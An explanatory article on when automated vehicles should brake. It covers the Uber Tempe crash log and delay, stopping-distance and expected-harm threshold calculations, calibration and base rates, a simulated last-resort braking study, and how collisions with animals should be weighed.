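# When an Automated Vehicle Should Brake, and Why Correct Braking Is Hard to Define

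## What a braking decision involves and what could make it correct

In automated braking, software slows or stops a road vehicle without a command from a driver. It ranges from emergency braking in a family car to the braking of a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The software decides many times a second whether to brake and how hard. Most of these decisions are easy, such as stopping when the car in front stops. Others are hard, and better sensors would only partly help, because competent drivers would respond differently to the same scene.

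If a fox trots onto a country lane 60 metres ahead of a car doing 80 km/h, with a van close behind, one competent driver might brake hard. Another, who has just checked the mirror, might ease off the accelerator and hope the fox keeps moving, because the van might not stop in time. The two drivers probably disagree about both how likely the van is to hit them and how much risk to people is acceptable to avoid hitting a fox.

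When an obstacle appears suddenly, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars, everyone agrees that the car should brake, but they may disagree about the timing. If the car brakes within half a second and still hits the child, some drivers will say that nobody could have stopped, while others will say that the car was going too fast for a street with parked cars. A collision in Santa Monica, California, raises a similar question. According to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, the robotaxi company Waymo reported that one of its vehicles had struck a child near a school, causing minor injuries, and claimed that the vehicle had braked faster than a human driver likely would have. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't settle whether the vehicle should have been going slower before it braked.

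A cautious driver slows to 30 km/h beside the same parked cars before anyone has appeared, though on most days no child steps out. An instructor might praise this precautionary slowing, but the driver behind, who has seen her do it on six streets in a row, might call it bad driving.

### Three kinds of system

Whether a braking decision is good depends partly on whether a human is also driving. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* covers most new light vehicles in the United States from September 2029. It defines automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a system that detects an imminent collision with something in or near the vehicle's path and controls the brakes to avoid the collision or make it less severe. A human drives the whole time, and AEB is meant to act when that person has braked too little or not at all, so its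 designers can let it wait until a crash is close.

Adaptive cruise control uses the engine and brakes to keep the gap the driver has chosen behind the vehicle ahead. It brakes routinely, even when no collision threatens, and the driver remains responsible for everything else.

An automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions, such as a mapped set of streets. It must handle early, gentle braking as well as emergencies, because there may be no person to brake. The same software responds to the fox, the child and the parked cars, and it also chooses the speed, which determines how bad each situation can get.

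### One decision, followed through

*Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes how current robotaxis make braking decisions. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the surroundings. Software combines their data, identifies and tracks objects, and works out whether any of them poses a collision risk. It then chooses how strongly to brake or whether to steer clear, based on the speed, the movements of others and the grip of the road.

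The best public record of those stages in a single decision comes from a failure. On 18 March 2018 a test car running the ride-hailing company Uber's developmental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had computed. The system is long out of date and Uber changed much of it after the crash, but the log shows how a wrong answer at one stage travels to the next. These are the entries in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

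| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between static and the left lane |
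| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static; partly in the car's path |

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no faults. But the software misclassified her, which made its predictions of her path wrong. It predicted an object's path from its class and previous positions, but stopped using those positions whenever the class changed. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object. It assumed she was standing still or, when it briefly classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, travelling along the lane she was in like ordinary traffic.

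The last stage was the brake command. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. On detecting one, the system held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it braked. If not, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, and did not brake fully even to reduce the force of the impact. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, but the delay also affected how the system responded to a real person.

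The crash had causes beyond the braking logic. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing causes. The NTSB also criticised Uber for deactivating the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking without replacing everything it did.

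### How much road it takes to stop

Physics limits how long any system can wait. A car moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. During the delay t before the brakes take hold it also travels vt, so the whole stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a car braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 48 metres to stop. A half-second delay before braking adds about 14 metres, for a total of 62. If a wet surface allows only 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles and the total rises to about 110 metres.

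Engineers often use time instead of distance. Time to collision is the number of seconds left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and path. For two vehicles in one lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car above needs 62 metres to stop, so for a stationary obstacle it must start responding while the time to collision is at least 2.2 seconds. If it responds at 5 seconds, gentle braking at 3.1 m/s² is enough. At 3 seconds, it needs 5.6 m/s². Waiting lets the software collect more evidence about what is ahead, but makes the stop harder for the passengers and anyone following.

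Time to collision can also miss danger. Two cars doing 80 km/h with 12 metres between them have no closing speed, so their time to collision is infinite, yet the car behind covers those 12 metres in just over half a second and is in serious danger if the leader brakes. Prediction errors also make the measure wrong. In Tempe, as long as the software placed the woman in another lane, it predicted no collision and so had no time to collision to calculate. At 45 mph, a car that builds up to 7 m/s² of braking within Uber's jerk limit needs roughly 42 metres to stop, the distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The log shows that 2.5 seconds before impact, the software still had her moving along the left lane. By the time it placed her partly in the car's path, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within those limits.

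### Four outcomes, and the trouble with counting them

A braking decision has four possible outcomes. If the situation calls for braking, the car either brakes in time (needed braking) or brakes too late or not at all (missed braking). If the situation does not call for braking, the car either brakes anyway (needless braking, or phantom braking when nothing is there) or correctly keeps going.

To compare systems by counting these outcomes over a million miles, someone first has to sort every situation by whether it called for braking, and no sensor records that. Crashes provide only limited evidence. A failure to brake when needed may leave a damaged car and an injured person, but needed and needless braking usually look the same afterward because in both cases the car slowed down and hit nothing. The more reliably a system brakes in time, the fewer collisions there are to show that braking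 was necessary.

Braking when in doubt is not a safe default, because needless braking can hurt people inside and outside the car. Mogg, citing TechCrunch's reading of workplace-injury data, writes that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025, largely from aggressive braking. Mogg adds that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation into Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox after two reports that its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcycles ran into the back of them.

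People call braking "needless" for two different reasons. Sometimes the system has made an error of perception. Zoox's test drivers, for example, described abrupt braking for road debris that did not exist. Such braking is indefensible, because the software would not have braked if it had detected the road correctly. The remedy is better sensing, and everyone agrees on what "better" means here. At other times something really was there, and people dispute whether it was worth braking for. The two drivers from the country lane would still disagree about braking for the fox even if a perfect sensor reported its species, speed and exact distance.

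The two can be hard to tell apart from outside the car. Zoox responded to the injury reports by saying that hard braking is sometimes necessary. That is true, but judging any particular stop requires knowing what was on the road. Some stops belong to neither group, such as the "nogo" events Mogg describes, in which the autonomous system shuts down over an internal fault and the vehicle halts regardless of the road ahead.

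### Three tests of correctness

Even if a vehicle's perception is perfect, there are at least three ways to define a correct braking decision, and people switch between them without noticing.

- **The collision test:** braking was correct if a collision would otherwise have happened.
- **The driver test:** braking was correct if a competent driver in the same position would have braked.
- **The harm test:** braking was correct if, on what the system could know at the time, it lowered the expected harm, meaning each possible harm weighted by its probability and added up over everyone affected.

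The collision test is the natural one for AEB, because AEB's legal definition refers to an "imminent" collision. Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to define that word. NHTSA declined in its response, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), on the ground that the rule uses the word in its plain meaning. It added that the rule requires only that the car not touch the test device, and does not dictate when or how hard the car brakes. This works well on a track, where testers have arranged for a collision to happen unless the car brakes, but on a public road one has to guess whether a collision would have happened if the car had not braked.

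Waymo's defence after Santa Monica applied the driver test. This test requires a reference driver, which is a model of how a competent human would have responded. The harm test requires probabilities and values, which are used to set a braking threshold, the probability of a real hazard above which the car brakes.

The tests can give different answers in ordinary situations. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a child who is standing at the kerb, facing the road. There is a 1% chance that the child will step out, and nobody is following the car. With the half-second delay and hard braking from the earlier example, the car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and under 9 metres from 30 km/h. If the child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 29 km/h if it was doing 50, but stops with 6 metres to spare if it had slowed to 30. Under the harm test, the car should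 slow down, because removing even a 1% chance of that impact matters more than losing a few seconds. If the child stays on the kerb, as happens 99 times in 100, slowing down was unnecessary under the collision test, because there was no collision to prevent. The driver test doesn't give a clear answer, since some competent drivers would ease off the accelerator and others would hold their speed and watch the child.

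If a motorcyclist is close behind the car, the harm test may give the opposite result, at least for sharp braking. The collision test gives the same result as before, because it doesn't take account of what is behind the car. It also depends on what the child did next, which nobody knew when the decision had to be made. It is therefore a poor guide for a designer, who has to specify in advance what the car should do. It is still useful in hindsight, because a system that brakes a thousand times for children who never move has probably overestimated the risk.

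### Writing it down

A designer who has settled on a test still has to express it in a specification, a statement of what the system should do that is exact enough to check its behaviour against. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) separate three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is what they build in, usually a simplified stand-in for the ideal. The revealed specification is how the system actually behaves. Uber presumably wanted a car that stops for people and does not brake hard for obstacles that aren't there. It built in a limit on deceleration, a limit on jerk and a one-second pause, and the car's behaviour in Tempe was much closer to that design than to the ideal.

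In Tempe, the design fell short of an ideal that nobody doubts, which is that the car should have braked for the woman. The fox case has no such ideal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical part, which is how to encode values so that the system reliably does what it ought to, and a normative part, which is what values to encode, if any. For braking, the technical question is how to get a car to act on a given weighting of fox, van and passengers. The normative question is what the weighting should be, which engineering skill cannot determine.

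Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", which for braking would mean that engineers could build a car that brakes reliably by any standard and let somebody else choose the standard later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, fits most easily with moral theories that also maximise a total. Rights and other fixed limits on what may be done to a person are harder to guarantee in such a system. The harm test therefore suits reinforcement learning better than a rule such as "never risk a child to spare the passengers a jolt", and a design team could end up with the harm test for that reason alone.

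Designers could try to avoid defining correct braking by having the vehicle copy good drivers. Rudner and Toner list driving among the tasks where learning from human demonstrations can work fairly well. Gabriel objects that someone still has to choose whom the system learns from, and that what people do or believe does not show what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. Rudner and Toner's view seems right where competent drivers agree, as they do behind a stopping car, because a system that copies them will brake acceptably without a theory of correct braking. Gabriel's objection seems right where drivers disagree, as they do about the fox. The designer then has to choose which drivers to copy, or blend their responses into a partial stop that neither side would defend.

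## How a system weighs a missed hazard against needless braking

The harm test leads to a simple rule for when to brake. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the thing ahead is a real hazard, meaning that the car will hit it unless it brakes. Let L be the harm of that collision, B the part of L that braking would avert, and C the harm that braking causes whether or not the hazard is real, such as a passenger's whiplash or a crash from behind. If the car does not brake, the expected harm is pL. If it brakes, the expected harm is p(L − B) + C. Braking is the better choice when

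p(L − B) + C < pL

which simplifies to pB > C, or

p > C/B

The braking threshold is the ratio C/B. It doesn't depend on L, so a designer needs to know how much harm braking would remove, but not how bad the collision would be in total. B and C can be measured in any unit of harm, as long as it is the same for both.

The threshold can vary widely, as these made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose braking for a possible pedestrian averts 1000 units of harm if the pedestrian is real, and causes 10 units either way. The threshold is then 10/1000, or 1%, so the car should brake even when there is probably no pedestrian. If a van is close behind, and hard braking therefore causes 200 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%. A car that ignored the van would brake wrongly at every probability between 1% and 20%. If braking averts only 5 units of harm and causes 10, the threshold is 200%, which no probability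 can reach, so the car should not brake even when it is certain of what is ahead. This might be the case for a cardboard box, or for a hedgehog if one places little value on the animal.

### Where B and C come from

Engineers can measure part of B. They can use physics to calculate the reduction in impact speed, and crash statistics to find the chance of death or injury at each speed. But crash data can't determine how those injuries compare with a passenger's sore neck, so somebody has to decide how many sore necks are as bad as one broken leg.

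Somebody also has to decide how much each person's harm counts. In the example with the van, 190 of the 200 units come from the risk of a crash from behind. A designer who thinks tailgaters are to blame for that risk might count it at half weight. C would then fall to 105 and the threshold to 10.5%, even though the sensors and the road are the same. A company might instead be tempted to add to C the cost of losing customers who dislike a jerky ride, which would raise the threshold and put pedestrians at greater risk.

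There is little public data on C. Some of the best comes from the workplace injury reports that robotaxi test drivers' employers file with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). TechCrunch analysed those records in August 2026. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, they contain at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Not all of these are evidence about braking. In one case, a fast-turning steering wheel caught a test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots, and that injuries rose significantly as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles.

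Some of the stops were probably needless. Besides the Phoenix case described earlier, Mogg mentions at least two in which a Waymo vehicle braked hard for no clear reason. SlashGear describes another case in which a Waymo vehicle braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver took 175 days off work. Braking was presumably right there despite the injury, but C belongs in the calculation even when the hazard is real, because hard braking can still hurt someone. A car that had started braking earlier might have stopped more gently and caused less harm.

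Mogg reports that Waymo responded that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said that it takes worker injuries seriously and that they were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Comparing injuries with exposure is reasonable because C is an average, but the relevant average is harm per hard stop. Neither reply, as Mogg reports it, gives the number of hard stops.

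The records also leave out most of the people whom braking can hurt. Zoox reports only its employees' accidents to OSHA, so, as SlashGear points out, it is hard to know how often passengers experience the same thing. The records would not include the motorcyclists who ran into the back of Zoox vehicles either. Following traffic may account for a large part of C. Not counting Tempe, the NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. Rear-end crashes can have causes other than hard braking, but a designer who estimated C from passengers' injuries alone would probably set it too low.

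### Why rare hazards produce many needless stops

The rule also depends on p, which depends heavily on how rare real hazards are. Suppose a car meets one hazard that calls for emergency braking in every 100,000 km, averages 50 km/h and makes ten braking decisions a second. Driving 100,000 km takes 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds, so the software makes 72 million decisions for each real hazard. If it wrongly detects a hazard in one decision out of a million, it will make 72 needless emergency stops for each real hazard, or about one every 28 hours of driving.

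When this system detects a hazard, the chance that the hazard is real is 1 in 73, or about 1.4%. That is above the 1% threshold from the first example, so the car should brake. The 73 stops cause 730 units of harm and prevent 1000. With a van always close behind, the same stops would cause 14,600 units of harm to prevent the same 1000. To reach the 20% threshold, the system could brake needlessly at most four times for each needed stop, which requires a false-alarm rate of at most one in 18 million.

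A designer can easily get this wrong by treating the detector's score as p. A neural network might give a shape a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian" because 90% of similar images in its training data showed pedestrians. If real pedestrians are much rarer on the road than in the training data, the true probability could be far lower. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about one in a hundred objects the software rates at 1% is a real hazard.

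The calculation makes four simplifying assumptions: the system never misses the real hazard, each hazard involves a single decision, each false alarm causes a separate emergency stop, and errors in successive decisions are independent. The last is probably the least realistic. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) studies a car that drives at constant speed along a single-lane road and brakes fully when its estimated distance to the nearest object falls below a set value. The paper notes that sensor frames are not independent, even if the software processes each one separately. For example, a cloud of steam that looks solid in one frame will probably still look solid a tenth of a second later.

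This dependence means fewer needless stops. If false alarms come in runs of ten frames, the 72 wrong decisions cause about seven stops. But it also makes missed hazards harder to rule out. Suppose each frame has a 1 in 1000 chance of missing an object. If the errors are independent, two frames in a row will both miss it only once in a million times. If they are completely dependent, a hundred frames in a row will still all miss it once in 1000 times. Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't know how dependent the errors are, so they assume the worst case when they argue that a car is safe. Even then, if the car encounters fewer than one object per 100 km and its miss rate is below 1 in 1000, they can conclude that it will have less than one collision per 100,000 km.

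The basic model in Vaicenavicius and colleagues' paper has a large gap because it leaves out the harm needless braking can do. In the model, the car simply starts again after a needless stop, so a car that brakes for everything may be useless but is never unsafe. In effect, C is zero, so the threshold is zero too and the safest car is one that hardly moves. Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge that a real unnecessary stop can harm the passengers or cause a collision with a following vehicle. They propose to estimate how often the conditions that trigger false alarms occur, how likely a false alarm is under those conditions, and how much harm a vehicle close behind would then do. These estimates could be used to calculate C for a particular kind of road.

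Missed braking is also hard to measure because hazards are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 in 1000 hazards, a tester needs about 3,000 hazards without a miss. At one hazard per 100,000 km, that is 300 million km of driving. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid driving that far by measuring two rates separately. Testers can measure the miss rate with obstacles they place themselves, and take the number of obstacles per kilometre from road data. In one of their examples, about 16,000 perception tests and 26,500 km of observed road would probably be enough to show that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1000 objects and that the road has less than one object per 1000 km, if the true rates are half those limits.

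### What another look costs

When a detection is uncertain, the system can wait for another sensor frame. The car from the previous section, travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road, needs 62 metres to stop. If it first detects an object at 90 metres, it has 28 metres to spare. It covers that distance in one second, enough time for ten frames.

Those frames can change the probability a lot. Suppose the first detection gives a probability of 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199, and the next frame shows something ten times as likely to appear if the hazard is real as if it isn't. The odds become 10 to 199, which is a probability of 4.8%. A second frame like that raises it to 33%. With nobody behind, the car should brake after the first extra frame. With the van behind, it needs both, and travels 5.6 metres while getting them. The second frame would usually raise the probability by less than this, because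 neighbouring frames resemble each other.

As long as there is road to spare, waiting only means that the car must brake somewhat harder. After that, the consequences of waiting worsen very quickly. If the same car starts its response half a second after the last moment at which it could have stopped, it hits the object at about 54 km/h. If it starts a full second late, it hits at about 76 km/h. B shrinks with every frame, so the threshold C/B rises while the car collects evidence.

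The rule p > C/B assumes that each moment is the last chance to brake, which is wrong when the car can still brake later. A car 90 metres from an object might have a probability just over the threshold and still do better to wait for one more frame, since waiting would lose almost none of B and the frame might show that the object is steam. At 62 metres, it would be wrong to wait. A braking rule should therefore include the remaining distance as well as the probability.

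### One second in Tempe

As described earlier, Uber's engineers made their system wait a fixed one second before emergency braking. According to the NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that she was fully in the car's path and the steering plan would no longer work, so the wait began. The car was traveling at 43 mph and slowing slightly for a planned turn at the next junction. Uber's design relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system didn't alert the operator until the wait ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

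The one-second wait alone does not seem to explain the death. The speeds in the log put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limit on jerk, it would still have hit her at between about 30 and 35 mph. If it could also have braked at 7 m/s² immediately, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. The Tempe police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. It would then have needed 21 metres to stop, so instant full braking might just have saved her, though no real brakes respond instantly. The wait and the jerk limit were both meant to prevent violent, needless manoeuvres, and the car could not have stopped in time with either in place.

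Uber's system made things worse by not braking hard to soften an impact it couldn't avoid. In terms of the rule, it treated B as zero unless braking could prevent the collision completely. But a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at 17 mph than at 39 mph, so B was large even when the car could no longer stop in time. The NTSB found that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

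After the crash, Uber shortened the wait in steps, tested the effect, and then removed it. It also let the car brake up to its limits to soften an unavoidable collision. The company told the NTSB that hard braking for false alarms did not increase. If that is right, the later software didn't need the wait. The wait may still have been useful in March 2018, because Uber had since improved how the software tracked objects, which should also reduce false alarms. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A car that recognised her that early could have waited a second and still stopped in time.

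### Warnings, light braking and full braking

A car has options between full braking and doing nothing, such as warning the driver first. Volvo's emergency system in the Tempe car, which was switched off while Uber's software was driving, was designed to warn the driver and then brake if the driver did not respond. Volvo simulated how the system would have performed, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had ignored the warning, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations without needing to stop, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at under 10 mph.

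These are a manufacturer's results for its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Still, the comparison with Uber's system is informative. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's detected an emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next.

A warning does almost no physical harm, but it helps only if a driver can act on it, and drivers who hear many false warnings may stop paying attention. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no warning stage. Light braking makes the trip slightly slower and less comfortable. It also switches on the brake lights, which gives the driver behind some notice, and it recovers some of the distance lost by waiting. If the car at 100 km/h slows at 2 m/s² during a one-second wait, it recovers nearly 8 of the 28 metres it would otherwise lose. Full braking prevents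 the most harm when the hazard is real, but it also accounts for most of the injuries from needless braking.

Because each stage has a different B and C, each has a different threshold. Suppose that full braking averts 1000 units and costs 10, as before, and that light braking averts 400 and costs 1. Light braking is worthwhile above 1/400, or 0.25%. To decide when to go further, the designer should compare full braking with light braking, and not with doing nothing. Full braking averts 600 more units and costs 9 more, so the car should switch to it above 9/600, or 1.5%. With the van close behind, suppose that light braking costs 5 and full braking 200. The thresholds are then as follows:

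| Situation | Brake lightly above | Brake fully above |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody behind | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| Van close behind | 1.25% | 32.5% |

A system that could only brake fully would have used thresholds of 1% and 20%. Adding a lighter stage makes the car respond earlier but wait longer before braking hard, especially when someone is close behind. The car will also respond needlessly much more often, though each needless response does much less harm.

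### A braking rule under test

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a last-resort brake designed for a test vehicle at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and reports tests of its decision rule in 400,000 simulated encounters. The brake has its own lidar and a cheap computer, and works separately from the main driving system, which sends it the planned path. From this path, the brake calculates the corridor of road that the car's body will sweep over the distance it needs to react and stop, and it ignores everything outside that corridor.

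The first experiment tested the shape of the corridor. In simulation, the car drove at up to 30 km/h on straight roads and on bends with a radius of 6 to 26 metres, and the team put a cylinder at the outer edge of its path. A simpler monitoring area, shaped like a parallelogram, detected the cylinder in every trial, but the car still hit it in 36.1% of them. On tight bends the cylinder entered the parallelogram only when the car was already too close to stop. A system can therefore detect every hazard and still brake too late. A strip traced from the car's two rear corners failed to detect the cylinder in 57.74% of trials. With the full corridor, the car detected every cylinder and hit none.

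The second experiment tested the decision to brake once something is in the corridor. The rule uses two kinds of evidence. Geometric evidence concerns how close the object is and how much of the corridor it blocks, which the system knows almost at once. Temporal evidence needs an estimate of the object's speed, which takes a few scans. It includes the time left before full braking must begin, and the ratio of the deceleration the car needs to the 7.5 m/s² it has available. Either kind can trigger the brake alone if it is strong enough. Otherwise, the system turns each into a score between 0 and 1, G and T, and combines them:

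combined score = 1 − (1 − G)(1 − T)

A geometric score of 0.6 and a temporal score of 0.75 give a combined score of 0.90, just above the trigger level of 0.89. In most cases the evidence must also persist for two or three scans in a row, and there are ten scans a second. This protects in the same way as Uber's one-second wait, but it adds only one or two tenths of a second after the first alarming scan. A car at 30 km/h travels at most 1.7 metres in that time.

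The 0.89 is not a braking threshold like C/B, because the combined score is not a probability and does not include any measure of harm. The settings still reflect the designers' view of the harms. Pan and colleagues say they chose the trigger level and the repeated scans to keep false alarms low.

They simulated two kinds of encounter, running 200,000 trials of each with the car travelling at 3 to 30 km/h. In one, a vehicle ahead brakes. In the other, an object about the size of a pedestrian crosses the car's path from the side at a steady speed. They added random errors to the rule's input measurements to imitate imperfect tracking.

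To score the rule, Pan and colleagues needed to know which trials called for braking. Because the trials were simulated, they could repeat each one and change only what the car did. They first ran each trial with the car holding its speed, to see whether it would hit anything. They then ran it with an "oracle", an idealised driver that has no measurement errors and brakes as soon as there is anything to react to. That moment is when a vehicle ahead starts to brake, or the first scan in which a crossing object overlaps the corridor. The oracle has the same brakes as the real system, which do nothing for 0.2 seconds and then take 0.15 seconds to reach full force. If the oracle still crashed, the team classed the collision as unavoidable and did not count it against the rule.

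| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Object crosses |
|---|---|---|
| No collision even without braking | 18 | 71,497 |
| Collision that the oracle could not avoid | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Collision that the oracle could avoid | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Avoidable collisions in which the rule braked (recall) | 99.95% | 75.80% |
| Harmless trials in which the rule braked (false positives) | 4 of 18 | 1.12% |

The rule did very well behind a braking vehicle, missing only 75 avoidable collisions, all of them during slow approaches to a vehicle that had already stopped. It produced four false positives in 18 harmless trials, too few trials to give a reliable rate. Harmless trials were rare because a car that never slows behind a braking vehicle almost always hits it.

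The rule missed about a quarter of the avoidable collisions with crossing objects. Pan and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the system is a backup. The main driving system should deal with a pedestrian who has been visible for several scans, so the backup doesn't need to intervene as often. That is a fair argument if the two systems rarely fail together, but these simulations did not test whether they do.

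The recall of 75.80% may also overstate how well the rule works, because it counts brake commands, not avoided collisions. Once the system has a stable track of a pedestrian-sized object, it tends to classify the situation as urgent only when the gap is already small. Pan and colleagues report that the command then comes on average 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the object. The brakes take that long to reach full force, so many of these commands could probably only soften the impact.

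Even with a false-positive rate of 1.12%, most of the rule's stops could be needless if harmless crossings are common enough. The simulation had about two harmless crossings for each avoidable collision, and 97% of the rule's brake commands in those trials were for real collisions. On a city street, harmless crossings are far more common. If there were 1,000 for each avoidable collision, the rule would brake for 76% of the avoidable collisions but would also brake needlessly about 11 times per collision, so only about 6% of its stops would be needed. By the made-up numbers from the start of this section, 6% is high enough to justify braking on an empty road but not with a van close behind.

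The oracle's verdicts depend on what it can detect and when. It classed 73% of the crossing collisions as unavoidable, but it could not detect the object until the object was in the car's path, and the simulated car held its speed until then. Some of those collisions would have been avoidable if the car had been going slower before the object appeared. A human driver might have noticed a pedestrian walking towards the road. The scoring also gives no credit for making an unavoidable collision less severe. The published totals imply that the rule braked in only about 12,400 of the 93,840 unavoidable cases, and this doesn't affect its recall.

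## Animals on the road

Animals are the clearest case in which perfect perception would not settle whether a vehicle should brake. Most people place an animal somewhere between a child, for whom almost everyone would brake hard, and a cardboard box, for which almost nobody would brake hard with a van close behind. They disagree widely about where in that range an animal belongs.

With perfect sensors, the car on the country lane could detect that it is about to hit the fox. But B, the harm that braking averts in the threshold rule p > C/B, includes whatever the fox's life is worth, which no sensor can measure.

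### What a collision with an animal can harm

The danger to the people in the car depends largely on the animal's size. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits an animal at 80 km/h and carries it along, the car slows by about 0.3 km/h for a 6 kg fox, 1.3 km/h for a 30 kg dog, 3.4 km/h for an 80 kg deer and 15 km/h for a 400 kg moose. This slowing is a minor danger. It is much more dangerous if a tall animal's body comes through the windscreen or the driver loses control.

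Collisions with deer rarely kill people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that over 1.5 million of them a year in the United States cause 150 occupant deaths and over $1 billion in vehicle damage (cited in Font and Brown, *Investigating the effects of roadside cover on safe speeds for autonomous driving*). That is about one death per 10,000 collisions and about $700 of damage per collision. In Britain, the government estimates 74,000 deer-related accidents and up to 20 deaths a year (cited in Plant, *Driving Past Animals*, 2024), or at most one death per 3,700 accidents. These averages include collisions at low speed and collisions in which the driver braked, so they probably understate the danger of hitting a deer at full speed.

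Animals fall roughly into three size classes. Small animals, such as squirrels and hedgehogs, are almost no threat to a car. Medium ones, such as cats, foxes and most dogs, may damage it. Large ones, such as deer, wild boar and moose, can injure or kill the people inside. Courts and companies draw the boundaries between these classes in different places, and most of the difficult cases involve medium animals.

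Sharp braking also endangers following traffic, and that risk is the same whether the car brakes for a squirrel or a deer. The type of animal therefore changes B but not C.

An animal on the road has an interest in not being hurt or killed. Some animals also have owners, who might lose a companion or a source of income. Even a perfect sensor could identify a cat but might not detect whether it has an owner. A designer who counts owners' losses would therefore need to use an average loss for all cats, and decide whether to protect a fox less because it has no owner.

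Animals are also hard to predict. To find out how fast a car can safely drive past roadside cover, Font and Brown simulate a deer that starts to cross 60 metres ahead. When the car comes within a set distance, the deer slows, turns once and speeds up again. Its new direction is random but based on how black-tailed deer fled from people on foot. Font and Brown acknowledge that a deer might not react to a car as it would to a predator, but better data was scarce.

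A search algorithm then looks for the deer behaviour that is hardest to avoid. One of the two simulated driving systems can steer as well as brake. It assumes the deer will keep its speed and direction, so its prediction is wrong whenever the deer turns. Font and Brown note that the worst crossing the algorithm finds might never happen on a real road. It is still a useful test case when people could die.

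Because animals change direction, B can be negative. If a car slows down, a fox that would have passed behind it may run into its path instead. Even with perfect perception of where the fox is now, the car would need to correctly predict what the fox will do next, and it would still have to decide how much the fox matters.

### What Waymo and Volvo have said

*How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how Waymo responds to animals of different sizes. David Margines, the company's director of product management, said that for large animals Waymo prioritises "reducing injury-causing potential" for humans through avoidance manoeuvres. For small animals, such as chipmunks and birds, he said the software accounts for the fact that braking or swerving "can be dangerous in and of itself".

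Both remarks fit the threshold rule. A large animal raises B because it can hurt the passengers, while for a chipmunk C may well be larger than B. But both are about danger to people and leave open whether the animal's own life counts for anything. They also leave out the medium class. Berk asks about porcupines, foxes and animals that might be pets, but reports no answer from Waymo.

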